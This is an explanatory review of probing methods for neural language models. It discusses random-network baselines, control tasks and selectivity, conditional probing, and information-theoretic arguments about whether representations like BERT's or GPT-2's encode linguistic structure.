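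Conneau and colleagues concluded that the architecture "must encode priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations". They pointed out that repeated multiplication by a random matrix marks each word's position. But this couldn't explain their result on the "semantic odd man out" task, in which a probe has to detect whether a noun or verb has been replaced with an unsuitable one. In one example, "ploy" was replaced to give "if it was real or a spoonful". The replacement can be anywhere in the sentence, and how often it occurs alongside its neighbours is not enough to identify it. Averaged word vectors scored 54.2%, near the 50% expected from guessing. The untrained LSTM scored 73.3%, and most of the trained versions scored within half a point of that. The untrained LSTM labelled 83% of a sample of sentences as altered, and Conneau and colleagues could find no clear reason for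 its errors.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, did not reproduce this result. On the same task, their random encoders scored 49.5% to 49.7%, which is chance level, and the trained encoders they tested reached only 53.0% and 54.5%. They also described a software artefact that affected random and trained encoders on other tasks. Programs process sentences in batches and pad the shorter ones with zeros. If the encoder includes those zeros when it takes the largest value in each dimension, zeros replace the negative values in some sentence vectors. In one set of film reviews this affected 23% of the sentences, and 91% of those were labelled positive, so a classifier could gain accuracy by detecting zeros. Something similar might explain the 73.3%, but Wieting and Kiela did not test that, and they used a linear classifier, whereas Conneau and colleagues used an MLP.

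In their main experiment, Wieting and Kiela tested the practical value of sentence encoders by comparing three kinds of random encoder with InferSent, which was trained on expensive labelled data, and SkipThought, which took about a month to train. Averaged over ten classification and similarity tasks, the best random encoder scored 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 above SkipThought, although SkipThought was disadvantaged by older word vectors. Most of the performance came from the pretrained word vectors. When they randomised those as well, scores fell by another 5.4 points on average.

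The random encoders did about as well as the trained ones on probing tasks where particular words indicate the answer. On tense, the best random encoder scored 86.6% and InferSent 86.8%. The random encoders were further behind on tasks where word order matters. In detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped, the best random encoder scored 62.9% and SkipThought 69.4%.

The simplest of the three random encoders multiplies each word vector by a random matrix, expanding it from 300 numbers to 4,096, and then pools the results. It receives only the original word vectors, with no information about word order, yet it scored 71.3% on the top-of-the-tree task, compared with 62.7% for pooled 300-number vectors. Wieting and Kiela cite Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem that a non-linear projection into more dimensions makes complicated classes more likely to be linearly separable. They recommend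 comparing any encoder with a random one of the same size, which Liu and colleagues did not do when they compared GloVe with ELMo.

### Is the neighbourhood enough?

Zhang and Bowman showed that untrained networks preserve more information about neighbouring words than trained ones, but trained networks may still preserve enough for a probe to use. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) ran the neighbour test on pretrained BERT and ELMo, using a small MLP with 64 hidden units that had to choose among 8,282 words. The probe named the next word correctly 62.3% of the time from BERT's third layer and the previous word 51.2% of the time from its second. Scores from BERT's context-free input vectors were around 12% or lower. From ELMo's first contextual layer, which is also its best layer for tagging, the probe named the next and previous words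 correctly about 44% of the time each.

These scores probably understate the information available to the probe, since a probe that mistakes one verb form for another has still found something useful for tagging. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore propose a "context-only hypothesis" as a null hypothesis: the probe learns its task using only the identity of the neighbouring words. They argue that researchers should be able to reject this hypothesis before claiming to have found linguistic structure.

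In their view, an untrained contextual network is a stronger baseline than the alternatives because its vectors can contain information about the same neighbouring words as the trained network's, but beating it still doesn't show that the trained network has learned linguistic structure. The trained network may just compress the context better, or keep more of the words that happen to matter for the task.

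This objection also applies to Zhang and Bowman's argument, since their neighbour test gave credit only for the exact word. Suppose a trained vector records that the previous word was "the", "a" or "this", but not which one. A probe on that vector would do badly on the neighbour test and very well on tagging. But a network that treats those three words alike has learned something close to the category of determiner, which most linguists would count as grammar. The disagreement is partly about what "linguistic structure" means, and Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that the field has no clear definition that separates extracting structure from learning a task.

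Kunz and Kuhlmann also question the use of small training sets. If BERT's middle layers encode syntax in an accessible form, they should have the biggest advantage when the probe has few examples. But when the task was to label the grammatical relation between two words, a probe on BERT's context-free vectors outperformed one on the sixth layer until the training set exceeded 1,024 examples. The context-free vectors identify words like "the" more cleanly, so a probe quickly learns the easy relations from them. Vector size also mattered. Joining ELMo's context-free vectors to a copy of themselves, which adds no information, made them outperform the contextual layer for training sets of up to about 2,000 examples.

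This contradicts Zhang and Bowman less directly than it seems to. Their smallest training set had about ten thousand labelled words, more than double the largest in these experiments, and at that size the contextual layers of their language models were well ahead of the context-free ones. They also compared against random vectors, while Kunz and Kuhlmann compared against trained word vectors. A probe trained on a few hundred examples mostly learns about frequent words. The advantage of a trained contextual layer appears with more examples, and its advantage over random weights shrinks again once the probe has enough training data to memorise.

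### One baseline or several?

"Untrained network" can refer to different baselines. Zhang and Bowman randomised the whole network, so their comparison measures the value of all the training together. Conneau and colleagues kept the pretrained word vectors, which isolates what the encoder learned beyond them. Results also depend on how the random weights are drawn. Wieting and Kiela tried six common methods with their random LSTM, and its average score on the ten practical tasks ranged from 69.4 to 82.3. Using only the worst method would greatly overstate the benefit of training.

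*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making the comparison a formal hypothesis test, which would set the result for a trained network against the results for many randomised ones. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper reports that a simple probe on a fully randomised BERT predicts the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. Applying the proposed test to probing removes some false discoveries and substantially reduces the size of many effects. Another 2025 paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applies the comparison to sparse autoencoders, a newer method for finding interpretable features in a network.

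Comparison with an untrained network can show that a probe's score is higher than random weights would produce. Equal scores are less informative, because a probe can reach the same accuracy by different routes. With all the labelled data, Zhang and Bowman's left-to-right language model and their untrained LSTM were half a point apart on supertags. With 1% of the data, the language model scored 76.2% and the untrained network 62.0%, which indicates that the language model had learned syntax that a probe could use. Training had organised the information in the language model, although it had access to only half of the context. The untrained network had access to all of the context, but the probe had to learn how to organise it.

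## What do control tasks and selectivity measure?

In Hewitt and Liang's control task, a probe receives ELMo's usual vectors but has to predict labels drawn at random. The untrained-network baseline instead changes the vectors and keeps the linguistic labels. ELMo cannot have learned random labels from text, so a probe that predicts them correctly in new sentences must have memorised them during its own training. Hewitt and Liang used a probe's score on the control task to judge how much the same probe could have achieved on real grammar by memorising.

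### Arbitrary labels for two sentences

A control task has the same possible outputs as a linguistic task. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang drew one of the 45 Penn tags at random for each word type in the vocabulary. Every token of that type then got that tag, whatever sentence it appeared in. They weighted the draw by how often each tag occurs in real tagging, so each tag was about as frequent in the control task.

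Suppose the probe's training text contains "They enjoyed the walk" and the test text contains "They walk the dog". The draw might produce these control tags:

| Text | Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | They | PRP (pronoun) | CD (number) |
| Training | enjoyed | VBD (past-tense verb) | NN (singular noun) |
| Training | the | DT (determiner) | VBD (past-tense verb) |
| Training | walk | NN (singular noun) | IN (preposition) |
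| Test | They | PRP (pronoun) | CD (number) |
| Test | walk | VBP (present-tense verb) | IN (preposition) |
| Test | the | DT (determiner) | VBD (past-tense verb) |
| Test | dog | NN (singular noun) | JJ (adjective) |

"Walk" changes from a noun to a verb, but its control tag is IN both times. A probe that learned this tag from the first sentence can apply it in the second, but it can only guess the tag for "dog", which it has never seen. A probe's highest expected score is therefore the share of test tokens whose types occurred in its training text, plus whatever it gains by guessing the rest.

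The control task would be useless without a fixed tag for each word type. If the experimenters drew a new tag for every token, a large probe could still memorise its training text, but that wouldn't help with new sentences, and every probe would score no better than guessing. With one tag per type, a probe can beat guessing on new text, but only by recognising the word and recalling its tag. Context doesn't help, and neither does similarity between words, because the tag for "stroll" is unrelated to the tag for "walk". Success therefore requires a vector from which the probe can identify the word, and a probe that has memorised the word's tag.

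The dependency version uses rules instead of fixed answers because sentences differ in length. Hewitt and Liang assigned each word type one of three rules with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If "They" were assigned the last-word rule, its head would be "walk" in the first sentence and "dog" in the second. If "the" were assigned to attach to itself, it would be its own head in both. These attachments don't form a tree, but the real task doesn't require one either.

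### What the ELMo probes could memorise

Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the difference between a probe's two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the linguistic task} - \text{accuracy on its control task}$$

They trained separate probes of the same design for the two tasks. The table gives their results on ELMo's first contextual layer. The probes used default settings, with 1,000 units in each hidden layer and no restrictions.

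| Task | Probe | Linguistic task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

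The smaller MLP scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on real tags and more than 21 points higher on arbitrary tags. Because it could recall the arbitrary tags for most of the words in new text, a high score from such a probe is weak evidence that ELMo had already grouped words by part of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the MLP's small advantage on real tags might come from its greater capacity.

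The linear probe also memorised a good deal, labelling 71.2% of tokens correctly on the control task. A few common words make up much of any English text, so a probe can reach a score like this without learning the label of every word.

On dependency edges, the smaller MLP predicted the control task's arbitrary attachments slightly more accurately than the real ones. It was 3.3 points more accurate than the bilinear probe on real edges, but its selectivity was 7.3 points lower. The bilinear probe's selectivity was 6.6 with default settings. Hewitt and Liang give 16.7 in their discussion, but their results table lists that figure for a version trained with dropout. Selectivity on dependency edges is hard to compare with selectivity on tagging, because a probe has to remember one of only three rules for each word instead of one of 45 tags.

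The control score shows how much a probe of a given design can memorise when it has no other way to predict the labels. A separate probe is trained on real part-of-speech tags, which it can predict in other ways, so it may memorise less. Memorising may also be easier with real tags, because similar words usually have the same one. Selectivity therefore doesn't show how much the probe for real tags memorised, and a selectivity of 26.0 doesn't mean that ELMo contributed 26 points of accuracy.

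### Smaller probes

Restricting a large probe might keep it from memorising too much. Hewitt and Liang tried five ways to restrict probes, looking for settings that lowered the control score without lowering the linguistic score.

Shrinking the hidden layer worked best for tagging. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the MLP still tagged 97.2% of tokens correctly, but its control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, which raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. A 10-unit MLP has to compress each 1,024-number vector into ten numbers before it chooses a tag. This probably does little harm to real tagging because words with the same tag can end up close together, whereas for arbitrary tags the probe has to keep thousands of individual words apart. A similar restriction on the linear probe raised its selectivity to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points. Hewitt and Liang concluded that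 commonly used probes, with hundreds or thousands of hidden units, were much larger than necessary.

Dropout, the most popular restriction at the time, did not improve the MLPs' selectivity on tagging. It randomly switches off a share of a probe's inputs and hidden units at each training step, which discourages the probe from relying on any one of them. When that share was 40%, the smaller MLP's selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1 and the larger one's from 4.2 to 3.4. Dropout did help the linear probe, and it helped the bilinear probe considerably. Researchers normally use dropout to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but a probe that recalls word labels also does well on test text, so a narrow gap does not show that the probe has stopped memorising.

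The other three methods gave mixed results:

- **Less training data** made tagging probes more selective, which suggests that they needed fewer examples to learn real tags than arbitrary ones. On dependency edges it substantially reduced accuracy on the real task.
- **Weight decay**, a penalty on large weights, worked for both tasks, but only at some strengths. It raised the smaller MLP's selectivity on dependency edges from −0.7 to 6.2, while accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5%.
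- **Stopping training early** made little difference on tagging and some on dependency edges.

Even after this tuning, linear and bilinear probes were the most selective. But the larger MLP was the most accurate on dependency edges, at 92.8% compared with 91.0% for the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang took this as a sign that a bilinear probe misses some of ELMo's information about syntax. They therefore did not rule out MLPs, and recommended considering both accuracy and selectivity when choosing a probe.

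### Which ELMo layer is better at parts of speech?

Several groups had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second, and had inferred that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and added an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained, context-free word vectors. Each control score here is the accuracy they reported minus the selectivity.

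| Vectors | Linear: real tags | Control | Selectivity | MLP: real tags | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, the first layer scored 0.6 points higher than the second on accuracy, but the second scored 5.4 points higher on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggested that a probe might tag more accurately from the first layer because it can identify the words more easily there, even if that layer doesn't represent parts of speech better. Word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, and the first layer is closer to the input words.

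An MLP probe tagged 97.1% of tokens correctly from the untrained LSTM, slightly more than from ELMo's second layer. By the previous section's standard, ELMo's second layer therefore failed to beat an untrained network. But the probe could also recall arbitrary labels for 95.5% of tokens from the untrained LSTM, compared with 88.2% from ELMo's second layer. The probe had poorer access to word identity in the second layer, so it must have used something else there to tag almost as accurately. Hewitt and Liang took this to be information about part of speech.

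"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" claimed that the second layer was more selective with every probe and on both tasks. This is slightly too strong, because the bilinear probe's selectivity on dependency edges was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second. Its accuracy on that task was also 5.2 points higher on the first layer.

A more basic difficulty is that the second layer's higher selectivity on tagging comes entirely from its lower control score, since its score on real tags was also lower. A layer could become more selective just by losing information about which word is which, without representing parts of speech any better. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* cautions that the result does not confirm the word-identity explanation and "merely reopens the question".

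*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) tested the explanation more directly. The researchers gave a linear probe each word's context-free vector alongside its vector from the layer they were studying, then subtracted the performance of a probe that received only the context-free vector. A layer no longer gains an advantage by making words easy to identify, because both probes can already identify them from the context-free vector.

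They measured performance as the number of bits by which the vectors reduced the probe's uncertainty about the label. For detailed part-of-speech tags, ELMo's first layer improved on the context-free baseline by 0.20 bits and the second layer by 0.16 without the extra vector, and by 0.21 and 0.20 with it. Easier access to word identity thus explains most of the first layer's lead over the second on tagging, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. For the type of grammatical relation between a word and its head, the lead shrank only from 0.18 bits to 0.13 with the extra vector, so the first layer does seem to make more syntax available to a linear probe on that task.

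### A lookup table with no learned parameters

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues agree that probing needs controls, but object to this one. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* they point out that a program with no learned parameters can solve the control task. It stores the label of every word type in the training text and returns that label whenever the word comes up again. For a new word, it returns the most common label overall. If $u$ is the share of test tokens whose types are new, and $e$ is the error rate from always guessing the most common label, its accuracy is

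$$1 - u \times e$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of test tokens are new and that guessing the most common label is wrong 85% of the time. The lookup table then scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.85 = 0.966, or 96.6%, which is higher than any probe in Hewitt and Liang's experiments on ELMo. They see this as a sign that the control task is trivial and unlike natural language. The control task always gives "love" the same label, even though the word can be a noun or a verb in real text.

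The control task is meant to be solvable by a lookup table. Such a table has no trained weights, but it has an entry for every word type, and building those entries is the memorisation that Hewitt and Liang wanted to detect. They described the same ceiling on accuracy. The table's selectivity is also sensible. Jurafsky and Martin reported that storing each word's most frequent tag gives an accuracy of about 92.3% on real tags. With the invented figures, selectivity would be 92.3 − 96.6 = −4.3, which is appropriately low for a method that recalls words and ignores context.

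The point about ambiguity is harder to answer. Because every control label depends only on the word type, the control task detects memorisation of individual word types, but not the memorisation of word combinations that Zhang and Bowman suspected. If a probe learned from its labels that "walk" is a noun after "the", this would not help it on the control task. High selectivity therefore does not rule out the context-only hypothesis of Kunz and Kuhlmann.

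### Should a probe be allowed to memorise?

A second objection concerns the aim of selectivity. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue that choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, although memorising is a normal part of knowing a language. Children, for example, have to learn words one at a time, because no general rule would tell them that "dog" means a dog.

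Hewitt and Liang were concerned with memorisation by the probe, not by the network. If ELMo learned from raw text that "dog" behaves like "cat" and "table", its vectors can reflect that, and a small probe needs only a few labels to learn that the whole group are nouns. If the probe instead learns word by word that "dog", "cat" and "table" are nouns, that knowledge came from the treebank's annotators. Selectivity penalises only the second case, however much the network has memorised.

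The objection is a good reason not to choose a probe for selectivity alone, since a probe too weak to memorise may also miss a property that the network stores non-linearly. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of errors shows the trade-off. They trained ten linear and ten MLP probes and found that the MLPs' main advantage was in telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", where the treebank labels "rental" an adjective. The MLPs did worse on names like "Environmental Systems Co.", and Hewitt and Liang thought these mistakes showed that the less selective probe misrepresented what ELMo had learned. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reply that the MLPs made fewer errors overall, and so misrepresent ELMo less. Their reply wrongly assumes that every correct tag is evidence about ELMo, even if the probe worked it out by itself.

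Selectivity can also conflict with simplicity. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) showed that if researchers care only about how simple a probe is, the best representation of a word is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position for that word and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. The paper called it nonsensical to conclude that such vectors contain more grammar than BERT's. A linear probe on one-hot vectors is simple, but it learns separate weights for each word, which makes it a lookup table. It would do extremely well on the control task and so have very low selectivity.

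Researchers also disputed whether "the representation encodes the structure" and "the probe learned the task" are alternatives. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, on information-theoretic grounds that the next section examines. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defend the distinction in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. They show that a probe can do well either because the vectors contain a lot of information about the label or because the probe closely fits the relationship between vectors and labels. These two explanations correspond to Hewitt and Liang's alternatives.

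Zhu and Rudzicz also claim that selectivity is nearly equivalent to the criterion that Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues proposed to replace it, which compares a probe's performance on the original vectors with its performance on vectors stripped of context. Belinkov repeats the claim in his survey, but the evidence for it is weak. The derivation assumes that the control labels are statistically independent of the vectors. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, because the labels and the vectors both depend on the word type. If they were independent, no probe could predict the labels in new text better than by guessing. Zhu and Rudzicz also ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by each criterion, in three languages, and found correlations of 0.09 to 0.16 between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. They regarded this as high agreement because ranking by accuracy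 and ranking by loss within a single criterion gave similar correlations, but that only shows that those rankings agree poorly too.

### A selective method that failed the control task

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case in which the control task and the untrained-network baseline disagree. To avoid training a separate classifier, they gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word in question and had it predict a special symbol standing for the word's part of speech. They kept GPT-2's weights frozen and trained only a prefix, a sequence of 200 artificial tokens placed before the text to steer GPT-2 towards the task.

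They tested this method and two ordinary probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last row gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

| Method | Trained GPT-2: real tags | Control | Selectivity | Random GPT-2: real tags | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
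| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Most common label | 12.58 | 6.58 | n/a | 12.58 | 6.58 |

On a model with random weights, prompting did barely better than always guessing the most common label, while both probes did far better. Li and colleagues concluded that prompting learns very little by itself, which would make it the most selective of the three methods. But on trained GPT-2, prompting scored 74.48% on the control task, making it the least selective by Hewitt and Liang's measure.

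Li and colleagues blamed the control task, which they argued assumes that the control score depends only on the probe. If that were true, the score would be the same for any vectors. But with random model weights, prompting's control score fell from 74.48% to 7.66%, and the two probes' control scores also fell.

They are right that a control score depends on the network as well as the probe, so researchers can't measure a probe's selectivity once and reuse it. But Hewitt and Liang did not need to assume that selectivity is fixed. Their comparison of ELMo's layers relies on the control score changing with the vectors, since they used the score to find out how easily a probe could identify words in each layer. Only the link between a word and its arbitrary label has to come from the probe alone.

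The 74.48% is a problem for prompting. GPT-2 cannot have known labels that the experimenters had just invented, so training the prefix must have stored them. Prompting can therefore learn a task, as long as it has a working network to help it recognise the words. Li and colleagues suggest that it may fail on the random network because the prefix acts like a set of small modules added inside GPT-2's layers, which random weights would disrupt. If so, the failure shows that prompting depends on GPT-2's processing, not that it learns little from the labels.

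### When the control task does not fit

Control tasks were designed for properties of single words. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Few sentences recur, so if each sentence had its own arbitrary label, the labels a probe memorized in training would not help it classify new text.

The same difficulty arises when researchers keep the words in the training and test sets separate. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in words, omits control tasks because no word type in its test set occurs in the probe's training data, so the probe cannot have memorised the answers word by word. This is a sound reason, and such a split guards more strictly against word-by-word recall than control tasks do. However, a probe can still learn a more general rule from its labels.

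Selectivity can be misleading when the training and test sets share no inputs. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses selectivity to track what networks learn during training. In some of its tasks, the probe predicts statistics of short word sequences, and no sequence appears in both sets. The paper scores these predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always giving the average. The probes could not predict arbitrary values for sequences they had never seen, so their control scores were negative throughout, and subtracting them made selectivity higher than the score on the real task.

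### Low selectivity when the property is there

Low selectivity means that a probe can learn arbitrary word labels from the vectors about as well as it learns the property. The representation may still encode the property, but the probe's accuracy alone can't show whether the probe relied on that or memorised a label for each word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, makes the same point, but it goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Selectivity needs a baseline, as accuracy does, because in Hewitt and Liang's experiments the linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 on an LSTM whose weights were never trained. The trained word vectors underneath already grouped similar words, and the random layer added information about neighbouring words.

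In more recent networks, selectivity can be low even when the information is present. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 language models, from BERT to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Some probes identified a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural. Others identified its lexeme, the dictionary word that forms such as "walk" and "walked" share. As with ELMo, linear probes were generally more selective than MLPs. Selectivity for inflection was between 0.4 and 0.6, where perfect accuracy is 1. For lexemes it was close to zero at every depth, even though linear probes on the early layers of English models were between 80% and 100% accurate.

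Li and Subramani attribute the high lexeme accuracy mostly to surface correlations. But the task would produce low selectivity even if the network represented lexemes perfectly. A word's form determines its control label and, apart from a few ambiguous forms such as "saw", its lexeme. If a vector identifies the word form exactly, a capable probe can learn either mapping and will score almost equally on both. Inflection is different because many words share each category, so a probe can learn what past-tense forms have in common, including the spelling "-ed", whereas the control labels have no such pattern.

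Selectivity can be negative while a network is learning the property. Two of the tasks in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* were to predict how far a word is from its head and how deep it is in the syntax tree. Both depend mainly on the rest of the sentence. Arbitrary word labels were easier to predict than the real answers because a linear probe can easily identify the word itself. In both networks studied, selectivity rose steadily during training but was below zero at every stage.

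## Can a representation contain more linguistic information than the sentence itself?

A representation cannot contain more linguistic information than the sentence itself. A network computes its vectors from the sentence with fixed weights, so identical sentences always get identical vectors. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues prove in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, provided no two sentences share the same vectors. Their proof uses a technical meaning of "information", so it does not necessarily leave probing with nothing to discover.

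### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is to someone who knows all the probabilities but hasn't seen the outcome yet. For a part-of-speech tag $T$ it is

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

Suppose that "walk" is a noun in half of its uses and a verb in the other half. The entropy of its tag is then 1 bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If "walk" were always a noun, the entropy would be zero.

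Now suppose that each use of "walk" comes with a vector $R$ that has only two possible values, A and B, which are equally common. With A the word is a noun 90% of the time, and with B it is a verb 90% of the time. Someone who knows these figures and sees the vector is still uncertain by

$$H(T \mid R) = -(0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

Mutual information is the uncertainty that the vector removed:

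$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \approx 1 - 0.47 = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

In a real experiment, researchers don't know the true probabilities, so they use a probe to estimate the probability of each tag. Cross-entropy measures how well these estimates fit by averaging $-\log_2$ of the probability the probe gave to the correct tag. It can distinguish probes that have the same accuracy. Of two probes that are both 90% accurate, one that always gives 70% to the more likely tag has a cross-entropy of about 0.64 bits, while one that always gives it 90% has the minimum, about 0.47 bits.

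### The case for the best probe available

The gap between 0.64 and 0.47 bits is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative. A probe's cross-entropy, written $H_q(T \mid R)$, is therefore never lower than the true conditional entropy, which gives the bound that Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues use:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

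The cautious probe shows that the vector contains at least 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 bits of information about the tag, and the true amount is 0.53 bits. Apart from sampling error in the test set, a probe can only underestimate this information, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy underestimates it least.

This contradicts the usual advice to keep probes simple. Suppose a linear probe on some layer gives an estimate of 0.36 bits and an MLP gives 0.50. A researcher who prefers simple probes would report the linear result, because the MLP might have learned the task by itself. But as a measure of mutual information, the linear result misses 0.14 bits that were in the vectors. On this view, there is no difference between learning the task and finding that the vectors encode it.

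The bound is tightest for the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out text, whatever its size, so the heading Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues give this argument, "Bigger Probes are Better", is too strong. A big probe that overfits its training data can be badly overconfident on new text. In the example, a probe that gives the likelier tag 99.99% is still 90% accurate, but its cross-entropy is 1.33 bits, so its estimate of the information is −0.33 bits. For each estimate in their experiments, the researchers trained 50 MLPs with randomly chosen depths, widths and dropout rates, and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data.

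### The theorem

Let $S$ be the sentence and $T$ the linguistic property. The proof has three steps:

1. **Processing cannot add information.** BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so by the data-processing inequality $I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))$.
2. **Nothing is lost if the vectors are distinct.** If each sentence has its own vectors, some function turns the vectors back into the sentence. Applying that function is also processing, so $I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;S)$.
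3. **The two amounts are equal,** because each is at least as large as the other.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues assume that each word's vector is unique to its sentence and position, so the result also applies to a tagging probe that receives one vector at a time. They conclude that, under their definition of probing, looking for syntax in BERT's vectors is nonsensical because the answer is known in advance.

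The proof doesn't use anything specific to BERT or to training. Hewitt and colleagues, in their work on conditional probing, point out that a system that gave every sentence its own arbitrary integer would pass the same test. Suppose "They walk home" is number 17 and "The walk tired them" is number 4. Someone who already knows the whole code can tell the tag of "walk" from the number with certainty. But the numbers don't help anyone who has to learn from examples, because the label for number 17 gives no hint about the label for number 18. Likewise, an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because the measure doesn't include the work of decrypting it.

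This leads Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues to doubt whether probing makes sense, while Hewitt and colleagues conclude from it that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". The integer code supports Hewitt and colleagues, because a measure that ranks it level with BERT doesn't capture what researchers wanted to know when they asked whether BERT had learned grammar.

### Do different sentences get different vectors?

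Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues call their assumption mild. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so they consider it vanishingly unlikely that two sentences would share a vector. But whether two sentences share one depends on the function the network computes. A network that averaged its word vectors would have just as many vectors available, yet it would give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same one.

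The "uncased" versions of BERT break the assumption because they convert text to lower case and strip accents before it reaches the network. "They saw Turkey" and "They saw turkey" become the same input, which removes the cue to whether the last word is a proper noun or a common noun, a distinction the Penn tagset makes. The theorem is therefore safer as a claim about the preprocessed text than about the original sentence.

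Nikolaou and colleagues replaced the counting argument with a proof for GPT-type networks. They treat the squared distance between two texts' vectors as a function of the network's weights. Because the network consists of smooth operations, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only for a negligible set of them. One hand-built setting of the weights that separates the two texts rules out the first case, so the two texts get different vectors for all but that negligible set. Exceptions exist, but someone has to construct them, for example by giving two vocabulary items exactly the same starting vector.

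They also searched trained models for pairs of texts with the same final-token vector. They counted two vectors as the same if they were less than 0.000001 apart. Among 100,000 texts, which make about 5 billion pairs, they found no matches in any model or layer. The closest pair in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. For a harder test, they took the ten texts with the closest vectors and extended each with every item in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for each of two models, and again none matched.

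Finally, they recovered texts from stored vectors. Their algorithm goes from left to right, trying vocabulary items at each position until the network reproduces the stored vector. On the smallest version of GPT-2, it recovered all 100 texts exactly, including some random strings of tokens, in 28 seconds on average. But it needed the network's weights and the vectors at every position. They did not show how to do this efficiently from the final vector alone.

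Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues chose to ignore the rounding that real computers do. Moderate rounding seems harmless. Nikolaou and colleagues found no coincidences even when they stored each weight in 4 bits. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports that rounding the vectors themselves in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models produced no coincidences at 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

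However, the proof for GPT-type networks does not fully establish the theorem. In these networks, a word's vector depends only on that word and the ones before it. The vector for "man" is therefore identical in "The old man slept" and "The old man the boats", although "man" is a noun in the first sentence and a verb in the second. The vectors at the end of the two sentences differ, but a probe tagging "man" doesn't normally receive them. For single words, the theorem holds only relative to the text up to that word. BERT avoids this problem because its vectors also depend on later words, but the proof does not cover BERT.

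### Control functions and gain

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues still wanted a baseline, so they proposed a counterpart to the control task. A control task changes the labels, while a control function $\mathbf{c}$ removes selected information from the representation. Theirs identifies the word from its BERT vector and replaces that vector with one that depends only on the word type, which removes the context. The gain is the information lost in this way, which equals the rise in uncertainty about the property:

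$$\mathcal{G} = H(T \mid \mathbf{c}(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

The researchers trained one probe on BERT's vectors and another on ordinary word vectors, then subtracted the cross-entropies, so in practice nobody has to build the function. Hewitt and colleagues observe that this is the familiar comparison with a lexical baseline, measured in bits.

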